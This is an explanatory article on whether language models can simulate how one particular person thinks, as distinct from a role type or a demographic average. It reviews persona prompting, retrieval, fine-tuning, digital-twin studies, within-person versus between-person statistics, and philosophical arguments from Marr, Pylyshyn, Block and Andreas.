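# Individualized cognitive simulation: can language models reproduce how a particular person thinks?

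## What it means to simulate one person's thinking

Individualized cognitive simulation is the use of a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, to approximate how one specific person thinks. It differs from two easier tasks, imitating a member of a profession and imitating a typical member of a narrower group. Suppose a patient asks a model three times about a cough that has lasted three weeks. The first time, the model is told to answer as a doctor. The second time, it is told to answer as a typical 55-year-old family doctor in Portugal. The third time, it is told to answer as one particular family doctor in Porto, call her Dr Matos, and is given twenty years of her letters, lecture notes and newspaper columns.

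The three answers are judged by different standards, though all of them may sound like a doctor's. The first is good if it contains sound medicine in a medical tone, and the second if it fits most Portuguese doctors of that age. The third is good only if it is what Dr Matos would have said, even where she disagrees with her colleagues or is wrong. Individualized cognitive simulation means producing this third kind of answer.

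### The term and its formula

Zhang and colleagues introduced the term "individualized cognitive simulation" in October 2025, contrasting it with the imitation of occupational categories. A model can pass for a lawyer or a nurse by drawing on what lawyers or nurses have in common, without documents from any particular one. Such a category, whether an occupation or a social group, is a role type. The word "cognitive" adds a further requirement. In role-play, a model produces text as if it were a given character or person, which Zhang and colleagues regarded as imitation of surface behaviour. They wanted to know how far models could capture the underlying thinking, though it is hard to say what would count as the same thinking.

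They wrote the task as a conditional probability:

P(response | stimulus, cognitive model)

The stimulus is whatever the person meets, such as the patient's question, a survey item or the opening chapters of a novel. The response is what the person then says, writes or chooses. The vertical bar means "given", and the cognitive model is whatever represents this person's way of thinking. P stands for probability, so the expression gives the chance of each possible response from this person to this stimulus. In the cough example, the stimulus stays the same all three times and only the cognitive model changes, from "a doctor" to "a typical Portuguese doctor of 55" to Dr Matos's collected writing. The formula also allows for the same person responding differently on different days. If Dr Matos would advise waiting on seven days out of ten and order an X-ray on the other three, a perfect simulation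 would show the same split.

Zhang and colleagues credit the formula to a chapter by three cognitive scientists, Griffiths, Kemp and Tenenbaum, in *Bayesian models of cognition*. In that tradition a cognitive model is something quite definite. The chapter starts from the assumption that human learning and inference roughly follow Bayes' rule:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

Here d is what a person has observed and h is a hypothesis that might explain it. P(h) is the prior, the person's degree of belief in the hypothesis before the observation. P(d | h) is the likelihood, the chance of the observation if the hypothesis is true. P(d) is the overall chance of the observation across all the hypotheses under consideration, and P(h | d) is the person's degree of belief in the hypothesis after the observation. In one of the chapter's examples, the observation is a cough and the possible explanations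 are a cold, lung cancer and stomach flu. A cold is the most probable because it is both common and likely to cause coughing.

Bayes' rule can also describe how two people differ. In an invented example where the only possible diagnoses are a cold and lung cancer, Dr Matos and a hospital lung specialist agree on the likelihoods: a lasting cough has an 80% chance given cancer and a 40% chance given a cold. The specialist starts from a 20% prior for cancer, because other doctors have already singled out the patients the specialist sees. Dr Matos starts from 1%. By Bayes' rule, a lasting cough raises the specialist's probability of cancer to 33% and Dr Matos's to 2%. Anyone who knows the priors and likelihoods can work out each doctor's conclusion and trace their disagreement to the priors.

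Individualized cognitive simulation uses the term "cognitive model" much more loosely, in practice to mean text added to a prompt. When Zhang and colleagues had language models continue recently published novels, the added text was, for example, a biographical sketch of the author, a list of the author's frequent words, or pairs of linked concepts such as cruelty and feeling. No known rule determines how such text leads to a response. The formula therefore specifies the input and output, but not whether anything in between resembles the person's thinking.

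### What a language model does with a description of someone

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train it, software first splits an enormous amount of text into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable. Trillions of these steps produce a base model, which only continues text. For example, it can produce a plausible second half of a letter from a clinic when given the first half. If the input is only a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since lists of questions are also common in the training text.

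Imitation of people falls out of this procedure. *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025) traces it to the training text itself: books, websites and social media posts contain a vast range of human expression, and a model that predicts such text well has to reflect that range. The procedure also explains why Zhang and colleagues' formula suits language models so well. A model assigns a probability to any response by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it:

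P(response | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

If the prompt contains both the stimulus and a description of the person, the probability a language model assigns to a response is already conditional on both, as required, though it may not be accurate.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. Developers typically train it further on example conversations, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. In *From Persona to Personalization*, a survey of role-playing systems, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) credit this stage with the ability to follow an instruction to play a part. A base model would treat "answer as Dr Matos" as text to continue, while a post-trained model treats it as an instruction. Post-training also gives the assistant a manner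 of its own, usually helpful, orderly and careful about facts, which could make the imitation less accurate if the real Dr Matos is curt and out of date on dosages.

A persona is the description of a person or type of person that goes into the prompt. Chen and colleagues sort personas into three kinds. A demographic persona covers a group and can be as short as "You are a mathematician", because the model draws the rest from its training. A character persona covers a well-known figure, real or fictional, who is already the subject of books and films. An individualized persona comes from data about a specific private individual, and developers keep updating it as the data grow. A system can combine all three, as in their example of a philosophy tutor that plays an ancient Greek philosopher (demographic), specifically Socrates (character), and adapts to the student over time (individualized).

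The Socrates example can mislead, though, because its individual data describe the student, and the tutor uses them to serve the student better, not to simulate the student. Much research on "personalization" is of this kind, but knowing what Dr Matos would like to hear is a different skill from predicting what Dr Matos would say. If a doctor is famous, the model may also have been trained on the doctor's books, so the name alone can elicit a lot of information about that person. For an unknown doctor, all the individual information has to come from the data that someone supplies.

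### Three ways of giving a model a person

The simplest way to simulate a person is through the prompt. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (2024) describes this as the predominant approach to role-play, and it is appealing because it requires no training. The prompt can hold far more than a line of description. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours, beginning by asking for their life story. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. To simulate a participant, the researchers put the whole transcript into the prompt, told the model to imitate that person, and asked a question whose answer was not in the prompt. For comparison, they built other versions of each participant from demographic facts alone, from a paragraph the participant had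 written, from survey answers, and from the survey and interview together.

A simulation built from data about one real person and used to predict that person's responses is called a digital twin. The amount of data used varies widely. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) uses four versions of a persona: a full one, a summary of it, one with only demographic facts, and an empty one. The demographic version hardly counts as a digital twin, because two people with the same age, sex, education and politics would get the same prompt.

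Many personas include a personality profile, usually based on the Big Five, which scores people on openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Psychologists measure these traits with questionnaires such as the 44-item Big Five Inventory, which Park and colleagues gave their participants.

Twenty years of Dr Matos's writing may exceed the maximum length of a prompt. Retrieval software works within that limit by dividing her archive into passages, scoring each for relevance to the question, and adding only the best matches to the prompt. *HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for predicting individual people's reasoning, reports a test of a version that picks the five most relevant exchanges from an interview with the person. More elaborate systems also keep a running memory. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes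 a small simulated town with 25 invented inhabitants, each created from a one-paragraph description. The software recorded everything that happened to a character and retrieved records by recency, importance and relevance. From time to time, it also had the model write more general conclusions about the character into the same memory.

Retrieval depends heavily on what counts as relevant. A question about a cough will bring up Dr Matos's notes on coughs but will probably miss her column on a rail strike, even if that column is the best evidence of how she weighs conflicting testimony. Missing the column might matter a lot when the goal is to copy how she thinks, though it hardly matters for copying her opinions on coughs.

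Fine-tuning changes the model's weights rather than the prompt, by training the model further on chosen examples, here the person's own words (*Prompting-in-a-Series*, 2025). Updating every weight takes a lot of computing resources, so researchers often train an adapter, a small set of extra numbers used alongside the original weights, which stay fixed. In LoRA, the most common method, the change to a large table of weights is the product of two thin tables. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has about 16.8 million numbers, while two thin tables of width 8 have only 65,536 in total. This small size makes it practical to keep one adapter per person. *InterviewSim* (2026) trains one for each of 100 people, using roughly 1,375 interview questions and answers per person, and compares the results with those of a single adapter trained on 1,000 people together.

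A model can be fine-tuned to simulate a person without training on that person's data. In one variant of their interview study, Park and colleagues fine-tuned a model on other participants' interviews, survey responses and answers to the target questions, then tested it on people who were not in the training data. Such a model learns how self-descriptions in general relate to survey answers, and the prompt still supplies the information about the individual.

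Researchers can also combine the methods. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo and Metaxas (2026) gave models more than ten years of one volunteer's private messages through fine-tuning, retrieval, a memory system, and combinations of these.

### Who wants such simulations

Survey researchers have shown some of the strongest interest in digital twins, because questioning a thousand people takes money and time and a thousand twins can answer overnight. Park and colleagues list uses such as piloting a questionnaire or trying out a policy before anyone has real data on it. According to Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, some companies already ask AI what the public thinks instead of surveying the public, a practice known as "silicon sampling". Pew has tested synthetic surveys itself in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and colleagues, 2026). The polling company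 YouGov (2026) promotes its own digital twins.

Other people want a stand-in for themselves. The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026) describes how Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, built an AI agent from podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications. It began as a drafting aid, and Allaire later opened it to more than 1,000 employees, who can try out ideas on it before bringing them to him. The same article reports that students in an online programme Harvard Business School launched in April 2026 practise investor pitches on video avatars of their professors. In creative work, Zhang and colleagues hope for writing tools that adapt to one author's way of thinking and expression. Role-playing characters are already common in games and chatbots.

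These users need different kinds of accuracy. A pollster can tolerate many wrong twins as long as their errors cancel out in the total, but an employee who asks Allaire's double about a plan gets only one answer, so there are no other answers to offset an error.

### What there is to copy

A model might copy five things from Dr Matos, and copying one well does not guarantee copying the next. Her expression is the most visible: the vocabulary, rhythm and jokes by which a patient would recognise her letters. Her opinions and traits, such as her view of the health ministry or how conscientious she is, are less visible. Her changes of mind are harder to capture, because the model has to predict where she will stand after hearing something new. Li and colleagues, for example, asked participants how their view of surveillance cameras would shift if operators kept the footage for only two days.

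A doctor's ways of framing problems should carry over even to subjects she has never written about. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (2026) looks for such habits in researchers' published papers, assuming that a person's patterns of thought persist across research topics and over the years. A simulation should also reproduce the doctor's choices and mistakes, such as what she actually prescribes at the end of a long day and the diagnosis she tends to miss.

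## A particular person compared with a role type or an average

### Four targets

Suppose a pollster asks people in Portugal how strongly they agree, from 0 to 10, that pharmacists should be allowed to prescribe antibiotics. A model's simulated answer could be meant to represent any of four things, shown here with invented numbers.

| Target | Definition | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | The mean answer across the whole population | 6 |
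| Role type | The typical answer in one category, such as doctors | 3 |
| Demographic profile | The typical answer among people who share a list of facts, such as female family doctors of 55 in Porto | 4 |
| Individual | The answer Dr Matos herself would give | 7 |

The average person may not exist. If half the country answers 2 on a rating scale and the other half answers 10, the mean is 6, an answer nobody gave. Yet *Beyond nomothetics and idiographics* (Phan, Modersitzki and colleagues, 2025) notes that psychologists who speak of "the population" often mean this hypothetical person.

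A demographic profile describes a group, as a role type does, but it looks personal because it lists facts about a real respondent. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of synthetic survey respondents, includes a profile of a 22-year-old Lithuanian woman with a university degree and less than six months in a non-managerial job at a small services firm. The model estimated her response to "I can plan my work so that I finish it on time". It put 15% on "rarely", 53% on "sometimes" and 30% on "often", for an expected score of 3.15 out of 5. Because the profile is purely demographic, another employee with the same entries would get the same probabilities.

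### Is an individual just a very narrow type?

One could keep adding facts to a description until it fits only one person. Thirty-three independent yes-or-no facts, each true of half the population, give about 8.6 billion combinations, more than the number of people alive. "Dr Matos" would then name a type with one member. Some survey prompts already move in this direction. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), the prompt for simulating each Baltimore resident contains a profile followed by that resident's own answers from the previous year's survey.

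The record of statistical prediction also favours treating people as combinations of attributes. Grove and Meehl distinguish formal methods, which use an equation or a table to arrive at a probability, from impressions formed in a judge's head. Gottfredson and Moriarty, in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgments in Criminal Justice Decisions*, report that formal methods outperform such impressions in virtually every decision-making situation researchers have studied, including psychiatric judgments and graduate admissions. In admissions, a table that uses only an applicant's attributes outperforms a committee that has read the whole file. These studies compare formal methods with human intuition, so they leave open how the table would do against an equally formal method that used the applicant's own history.

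The best argument on the other side is that a narrowly defined type may have too few members to average. A researcher can estimate the typical answer of 55-year-old female family doctors in Porto by averaging the answers of several. If the definition includes all 33 facts, only Dr Matos fits it, and the average is the very answer the researcher was trying to predict. The researcher has to leave some facts out, which requires knowing which ones matter. *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* raises this problem for subgroups of patients. Mood disorders are associated with higher levels of the hormone cortisol on average, but when researchers followed 30 people individually, the relation between mood and cortisol differed greatly from person to person. It is often unclear which characteristics would sort such people into groups.

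The narrow-type view is correct almost by definition as a way to classify people, but it works for prediction only to the extent that people who share the chosen facts also resemble each other in whatever the model has to predict. That may often be true of opinions, but it is a less safe assumption about how a person's behaviour changes between situations, which is a large part of what a simulation of thinking has to get right.

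### Differences between people and changes within one person

Psychologists have long argued about this distinction using two terms that the German philosopher Wilhelm Windelband coined in 1894. Nomothetic sciences look for general laws, and idiographic sciences study the particular. The American psychologist Gordon Allport popularised the terms in English, mostly using "nomothetic" for research on populations and "idiographic" for the study of one person. Allport held that individuality was more than the sum of a person's attributes, and wanted research to find the regularities within a single personality. According to Phan and colleagues, the word "nomothetic" has caused confusion ever since, because it covers both patterns across a population and laws that hold for every person in it. Evidence of a pattern across a population does not show that it holds for each person.

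Peter Molenaar turned this into a mathematical argument in *A manifesto on psychology as idiographic science* (2004). Population statistics describe the process inside each member only if that process is ergodic. Hamaker and Schuurman (2025), in *Ergodicity in psychology*, explain that an ergodic process must be stationary (its mean, variance and correlations stay the same over time) and homogeneous (these quantities are the same for everybody). Psychological processes rarely meet both conditions, because learning violates the first and ordinary differences in temperament violate the second.

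Typing shows how badly the inference can go wrong. Dhakal, Feit and colleagues (2018), in *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes*, analysed 168,960 volunteers who each copied out 15 sentences. The fastest tenth, above about 78 words a minute, left 0.71% of the text wrong, while the slowest tenth, below about 26 words a minute, left 1.78% wrong. The fast typists also made fewer corrections, using the backspace or delete key for 3.4% of keypresses, against 9.05% for the slow ones. Across all participants, speed and uncorrected errors had a correlation of −0.21, so faster people tended, weakly, to be more accurate.

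Because skill makes some people both faster and more accurate than others, speed and accuracy can rise together across people. Within one person the relation reverses, and hurrying leads to more mistakes. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013) list this speed–accuracy trade-off among several such reversals in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*.

In an invented example, Ana types 40 words a minute with 2% errors, and Rui types 80 with 1%. Typing 10 words a minute faster would raise either typist's error rate by one percentage point. Someone who knew only their speeds and error rates would conclude that each extra 10 words a minute goes with an error rate 0.25 percentage points lower, and would predict 1.75% for Ana at 50 words a minute. Her error rate would actually rise to 3%, so the prediction gets both the direction and the size of the change wrong.

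People can also differ in the direction of change. In an example Hamaker and Schuurman give, based on a 1993 study of schoolchildren's effort, some children worked harder after feeling more in control of a task, while others relaxed. *Person, Population, Mechanism* describes a similar result from a reanalysis of six samples. More fearful people also avoided more, but in some individuals fear and avoidance were unrelated over time, and a few people were more likely to approach a situation when afraid.

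This matters for a language model because much of its training text is closer to a snapshot of many people than to a long record of any one of them. If asked how Dr Matos's prescribing changes at the end of a long day, the model might draw on the difference between doctors in busy clinics and doctors in quiet ones. But busy clinics may have sicker patients, in which case the difference would not show how tiredness affects Dr Matos.

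Such a model may still learn something about change within a person, because its training text includes diaries, blogs that run for years, and textbooks that state the speed–accuracy trade-off. Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024), in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, accept Molenaar's point about direct statistical inference, but note that researchers discovered that smoking causes cancer largely by comparing different people. Data on differences between people can support a theory that has implications for change within a person, and vice versa. A model could plausibly do something similar, but it would learn how people in general change when they are tired or rushed. Finding out whether Dr Matos changes in the same way requires observing her in more than one situation.

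### A prediction as a compromise

A good prediction about an individual still makes use of the group. Suppose the mean answer among doctors with Dr Matos's profile is 4, and one of her newspaper columns reads like the work of someone who would answer 7. The first number serves as the prior and the second as the personal evidence. The prediction is a weighted average of the two:

prediction = (1 − w) × prior + w × evidence

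With a weight w of 0.3, the prediction is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 7 = 4.9. Her real answer in the invented poll is 7, so the prediction is 2.1 too low. It is still a sensible prediction, because a column is an unreliable guide to a survey answer. Many doctors whose columns read like a 7 were exaggerating for effect or thinking of one bad week, and their real answers are closer to 4.

The weight depends on how much doctors differ and how noisy the evidence is:

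w = variance between people / (variance between people + variance of the noise)

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If the variance is 3 between doctors and 7 for the noise in one column, w is 3/(3 + 7), or 0.3. The group matters less as the personal record grows. Averaging five columns with independent errors cuts the noise variance to 7/5, or 1.4, which raises w to 0.68. If those five columns average 7, the prediction rises to 6.0. With twenty columns and the same average, it reaches 6.7.

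Good predictions therefore vary less than the answers they predict. With w at 0.3, the predictions for all the doctors have a variance of 0.9, while the doctors' real answers have a variance of 3. Stretching the predictions to match that variance would raise their average squared error from 2.1 to 2.7. The error is 3 for answering 4 every time and 7 for taking each column at face value.

Narrow spread is therefore not a fault in itself when the goal is one best guess per person. But a pollster who wants to know how many doctors strongly agree needs simulated answers that vary as much as real ones. Drawing each doctor's answer at random from those still plausible given the column could provide that variation, but in this example it would double the average squared error per doctor to 4.2. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), which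 uses data from the 2022 General Social Survey in the United States, similarly reports that such prompt changes can make the overall distribution of answers fit worse.

### How much a profile can tell

By the same reasoning, demographic facts can contribute only so much. R² is the share of the variance in people's answers that a set of facts accounts for. If R² is 0.05, even the best predictions from those facts have only 5% of the variance of the real answers, and most of what distinguishes one person from another is missing from the prompt.

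Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured how much facts about people explain their ratings of short texts, for example for toxicity, politeness or irony. The facts were mostly demographic, with attitudes or habits in a few cases. They explained at most 10.6% of the variance in ratings, and less than 5% in seven of the ten datasets. By comparison, a regression on the 2012 US presidential vote explained 71.9%. That regression included political attitudes and behaviour as well as demographics, so it doesn't show that age and sex alone predict a vote. Votes in a polarised country are also much easier to predict than reactions to a short text.

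Hu and Collier then added the facts to the prompts of several language models. The gains were small and irregular. GPT-4's predictions explained 3% of the variance in irony judgments without the facts and 5% with them, but on one toxicity dataset the share fell from 56% to 53%. In a further test with 600 survey respondents and 21 questions, the models did better on questions where the facts were more informative. One of the best models captured 81% of the variance that a linear regression trained on the real answers could explain. Where the regression explains 72% of the total variance, the model would therefore explain about 58%. Where the regression explained less than 10%, the models' predictions often explained nothing.

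They suggested two reasons. First, the facts describe groups, while a person's identity is partly individual. This would hold for any model, however capable, if the prompt contained only those facts. Second, models may treat a group as more uniform than it is, a fault that could disappear in better models.

Researchers have since tried putting more informative material in the prompt. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) builds each persona from the survey attributes that matter most for the question. Others give the model the person's own words, as Park and colleagues did with two-hour interviews. Overall results have changed less than one might expect. *The Average Patient* (2026), a study of simulated psychiatric patients, reports that earlier survey research found simulated answers vary less than real ones and match individuals worse than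 aggregates. In Psych-201, a large collection of data from psychology experiments, adding descriptions of the participants did not improve predictions of their behaviour.

### Following the person or a generic expectation

A person's own writing should carry more information about that individual than a profile does. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (November 2026), Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues tested whether models use that information. They collected Facebook posts, typically about 870 words per person, from 125 people who had also completed a Big Five questionnaire. GPT-4 and three small open models (Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral) then answered a 60-item personality questionnaire, on a five-point scale, as the person who wrote the posts. The models received either the whole questionnaire in one prompt or one item at a time. The researchers converted the answers into trait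 scores and compared them with the person's real scores.

The baseline comparisons are the most useful part of the design. Each model also filled in the questionnaire without seeing any posts, which showed its default answers. Other baselines were the midpoint of the scale, the mean of an earlier internet sample of more than 130,000 people, and a random draw from a distribution based on that sample.

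On openness, with one item at a time, GPT-4's average error was 0.50 points with the posts, well below the 0.68 of the random draw. But its error without the posts was 0.58, and Gemma's was slightly lower without them (0.47) than with them (0.49). The random draw is also an easy baseline to beat, because for a bell-shaped trait, predicting the mean for everyone uses no information about individuals and still produces about 29% less error than drawing at random from the same population.

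Some of the apparent successes are doubtful for a related reason. With the whole questionnaire in one prompt, adding the user's posts cut Llama's error on agreeableness from 1.33 to 0.68. But Llama did unusually badly without the posts, and Gemma's error was only 0.57 without them. Any human writing, not just the user's own, might have moved Llama's answers closer to ordinary ones. None of the baselines tested this by giving Llama another user's posts.

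Errors were largest for people with unusual trait values. GPT-4's overall error on openness was 0.50, but its error was about 1.1 for the quarter of people with the lowest scores, 0.4 for the middle half and 0.2 for the top quarter. The median openness score was 4.25 out of 5, so a model that rated everyone as very open would show much the same pattern. Di Cursi and colleagues read such results as a drift back towards average answers. This drift alone does not prove that a model ignored the posts, because the compromise formula also produces larger errors for unusual people. With a weight of 0.3 and a mean of 4, even the best predictor would on average predict 5.2 for doctors whose real answer is 8.

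Another of their tests avoids this ambiguity. The researchers gave the models each person's actual Big Five scores instead of the posts and asked for questionnaire answers to match. This evidence about the person is about as strong as it could be, so a model has no good reason to stay near the average. The three open models still tended to stay near it for people at one end of the scale or the other. GPT-4 did better than the baselines for low, middle and high scorers on extraversion and neuroticism, and less clearly on the other three traits. When it had only the posts, its most convincing result was on agreeableness. GPT-4 is therefore a partial exception, more for acting out a known personality than for inferring one from text. It dates from 2023, and the open models have only seven or eight billion weights, so current models may well do better.

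Longer text did not reliably reduce error, as it should tend to do if a model were accumulating evidence about a person. For the six longest texts, GPT-4's error sometimes fell, sometimes stayed flat and sometimes rose as the researchers added more posts. On the longest text, the open models fluctuated more than GPT-4, and Gemma stopped giving valid answers beyond roughly 3,500 words. Six people are too few for a firm conclusion, and Facebook posts may contain little about some traits, in which case a longer sample would add mostly noise.

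## Giving the same answers and thinking the same way

A model could reproduce a person's answers through reasoning that the person never uses. Suppose Dr Matos opposed all twelve measures the health ministry proposed in the past decade, and every one would have added paperwork. One simulation rejects whatever comes from the ministry, and another rejects whatever adds paperwork. Both match her record perfectly. Then the ministry proposes to abolish a form. Dr Matos welcomes the plan, and the paperwork simulation accepts it, but the ministry simulation rejects it.

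A simulation can therefore match a person's recorded answers, their answers in new situations, or the process that produces those answers. Each standard is harder to meet than the one before, though the last two are hard to separate. Perhaps Dr Matos dislikes paperwork because it takes time away from patients, and would welcome a form that saved time overall. The paperwork simulation would get that case wrong, but nobody would notice until someone proposed such a form.

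### Levels of description

In *Vision* (1982), David Marr gave cognitive scientists a standard vocabulary for this distinction by describing information-processing systems at three levels. The computational level specifies what a system works out and why. The algorithmic level specifies how the system represents information and what steps it takes. The implementational level specifies the physical parts that carry out those steps.

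Dr Matos, a colleague and a phone app each calculate a dose of paracetamol for a child who weighs 14 kilograms, at 15 milligrams per kilogram. All three arrive at 210 milligrams, so they do the same thing at the computational level. They use different algorithms, however. Dr Matos multiplies 14 by 10, halves the result and adds the two numbers (140 + 70). Her colleague finds the row for 14 kilograms in a printed table, and the app multiplies binary numbers. At the implementational level, the two doctors use neurons and the app uses transistors.

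The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished two ways in which a computer program can match a mind. Under weak equivalence, the program gives the same output as the mind for every input. Under strong equivalence, it also goes through the same steps, whatever hardware it runs on. The app is weakly equivalent to Dr Matos at working out doses. A program that multiplied by ten, halved and added would come much closer to strong equivalence. No experiment can confirm even weak equivalence, because it covers every possible input and a test covers perhaps a few hundred.

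Nobody can watch the steps in a person's head, so psychologists rely on indirect evidence. *What Is Cognitive Psychology?*, a textbook, lists four kinds, and the dose calculation can illustrate most of them:

- Relative complexity: Dr Matos needs longer for a child of 13.7 kilograms than for one of 10, while finding a row in a table takes about the same time for any weight.
- Errors: if Dr Matos forgets to add the half, she arrives at 140 milligrams. If her colleague slips down a row, the result is 225.
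- Intermediate states: someone who interrupts Dr Matos halfway will find that she has the number 140 in mind.
- Cognitive penetrability: some processes change with what a person believes and others do not. An optical illusion persists even when the viewer knows about it, which suggests that the process behind it is built in.

Researchers disagree about whether such evidence can ever settle the matter. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that it cannot decide between rival models of cognition unless the states in those models correspond to types of brain state, so research on mental procedures must be combined with research on the brain. For simulating Dr Matos, it would be useful to achieve even a coarser match, covering which considerations she brings to a question, how much weight she gives them and how they lead to her conclusion.

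### An archive of every answer

Two systems can give the same answers through very different processes, as a thought experiment from 1981 shows. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block imagined a list of every hour-long typed conversation between two people in which one party's replies all make sense. The list is enormous but finite. When a user types a sentence, a simple machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one and prints the next line. After the user replies, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. The machine would give sensible answers to anything, yet in Block's view it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the people who compiled the list did all the thinking.

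Block's machine was already close to a simulation of an individual. Block expected that the programmers would have to imagine a definite personality, such as "my Aunt Bertha", to write convincing replies. They could even work out her replies from a psychological theory of her. If they used Dr Matos instead, the list would contain what she would reply in every possible conversation. It would match her even on subjects she has never discussed, including the abolished form. But the software would find her reply only by comparing strings of letters, without weighing paperwork against patients' time.

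Such an archive could not exist in practice. Block considered a rough estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful twenty-word sentences, which gives 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations of a hundred sentences, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his argument is about what the word "intelligence" means. But the size matters for judging a real system, because no language model can store an answer to every question. If one does well on questions that its data doesn't answer, it must work the answers out somehow, though it might still use shortcuts. Block mentions a hybrid that combines a smaller stock of conversations with tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot, which picked out words such as "father" and responded with a set question.

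A more realistic worry is that a system may only pass on someone else's thinking. In another of Block's examples, a man plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other, so he plays brilliantly without understanding the game. A digital twin does something similar if it finds the right paragraph in Dr Matos's columns and rewords it. The answer reflects thinking she did years ago, and the twin may have no useful answer to a question she never wrote about.

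Not all philosophers accept Block's verdict. *Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar imagines replacing a person's brain with a computer that looks up every pattern of incoming signals in a vast set of spreadsheets and sends the listed commands to the muscles. Pelczar defends a version of the view that a system with the same inputs and outputs as a brain has the same cognitive properties, whatever lies in between. Even this gives little support to the claim that a chatbot imitating Dr Matos thinks as Dr Matos does, because the view requires a match across everything the senses can receive and the body can do, and written answers are a tiny part of that.

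Human impersonators are a more familiar example of the distinction. Suppose two actors have studied Dr Matos for years. One has memorised her opinions and manner. The other has learned to work through the questions she asks: who paid for the trial, how many of the patients were over 80, and what the change would do to her waiting room. Both can fool her colleagues over dinner, but the second will probably come closer to her opinion of a drug that came out last week. Individualized cognitive simulation needs something like the second actor, who reproduces how she gets from considerations to a conclusion without sharing her beliefs. Whether a model has beliefs or experiences of its own is a separate question.

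### What predicting text can teach a model

There is a serious argument that training on text produces more than surface imitation. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, starts from the fact that people write for reasons. A writer has beliefs and desires, forms an intention to communicate something, and expresses it in words. A language model sees only the words. To predict how a text continues, though, it helps to work out what kind of writer produced the beginning:

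P(next words | text so far) = Σ P(next words | writer, text so far) × P(writer | text so far)

Σ means a sum over all possible writers. Andreas gives the example of a sentence that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". To continue it, the model has to predict what else someone who believes this would believe, although few people in the training text believe it. So a model that predicts text well should come to represent writers' beliefs and goals, even though nobody has labelled them.

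Andreas demonstrated the idea with an artificial encyclopedia. Some of its authors believed one set of statements, some believed another, and some believed both, contradictions included. Each article had a single author. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 articles without information about who wrote them. A simple classifier could identify an author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state halfway through an article. When Andreas set the internal state to the average for the first type of author, the network generated that type's statements 89% of the time. The network could therefore imitate an author with consistent beliefs without having consistent beliefs itself.

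Every step of the argument is open to challenge. Text depends on more than its writer's beliefs and goals. Andreas acknowledges that emotion affects writing, that some texts have no particular communicative purpose, and that automated processes generate others. An editor has cut Dr Matos's columns, and her referral letters follow a hospital template, whose cautious wording a model could easily mistake for her own.

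Training rewards a model for inferring a writer's beliefs and goals only as far as this improves its predictions, and inferring the writer's type may be enough for that. The encyclopedia cannot test whether a model infers anything more specific, because all authors who share a type hold identical beliefs. Training measures a model's error on each token as −log₂ of the probability it gave to the token that followed. In an invented example, the next word in a letter is "wait", as in advice to wait and see. A model with no information about the writer gives this word a probability of 1%. Recognising that the writer is a family doctor raises it to 20%, and recognising Dr Matos raises it to 25%. The error falls from 6.6 bits to 2.3 when the model recognises the type, and only slightly further, to 2.0, when it recognises the individual.

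This objection seems to me<br>

strong but incomplete. Small gains add up over twenty years of writing, and for some words, such as a pet phrase or the name of an old rival, the individual matters far more than the type. Fine-tuning on Dr Matos's own texts also shifts the balance, since it rewards only what helps to predict her. Much of that reward may still go to her style.

Finally, a good predictor might not need to represent beliefs and goals. Andreas cites some direct evidence from real text that language models do represent parts of them. Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found a single unit that tracked whether a review was favourable. The unit predicted this with 92% accuracy, and fixing its value changed the tone of the reviews the network generated. In another experiment, a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith"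 raised a model's share of truthful answers from about 38% to 58%. Andreas describes such findings as covering narrow parts of belief and intention. They come from models far weaker than today's, so they don't establish a limit on what current models can represent.

Even if all of this holds, two doctors can share the same beliefs and goals and still reason differently, one settling on the first sufficient reason while the other lists every pro and con. The argument from text prediction gives reason to expect that a model will infer what a writer believes and wants, but less reason to expect that it will combine those beliefs as the writer does.

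### A character the model has not settled on

A language model also starts with a range of possible characters rather than one definite person, and each new sentence narrows the range to those that fit the text so far. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) compares the model to an improviser rather than an actor who has studied a part. Its main example is the game of 20 questions. A human player thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot generates answers that fit its earlier ones, and if the user regenerates the final reveal, it may name a different object that fits just as well. The paper adds that a chatbot could commit to an object by recording it in hidden notes.

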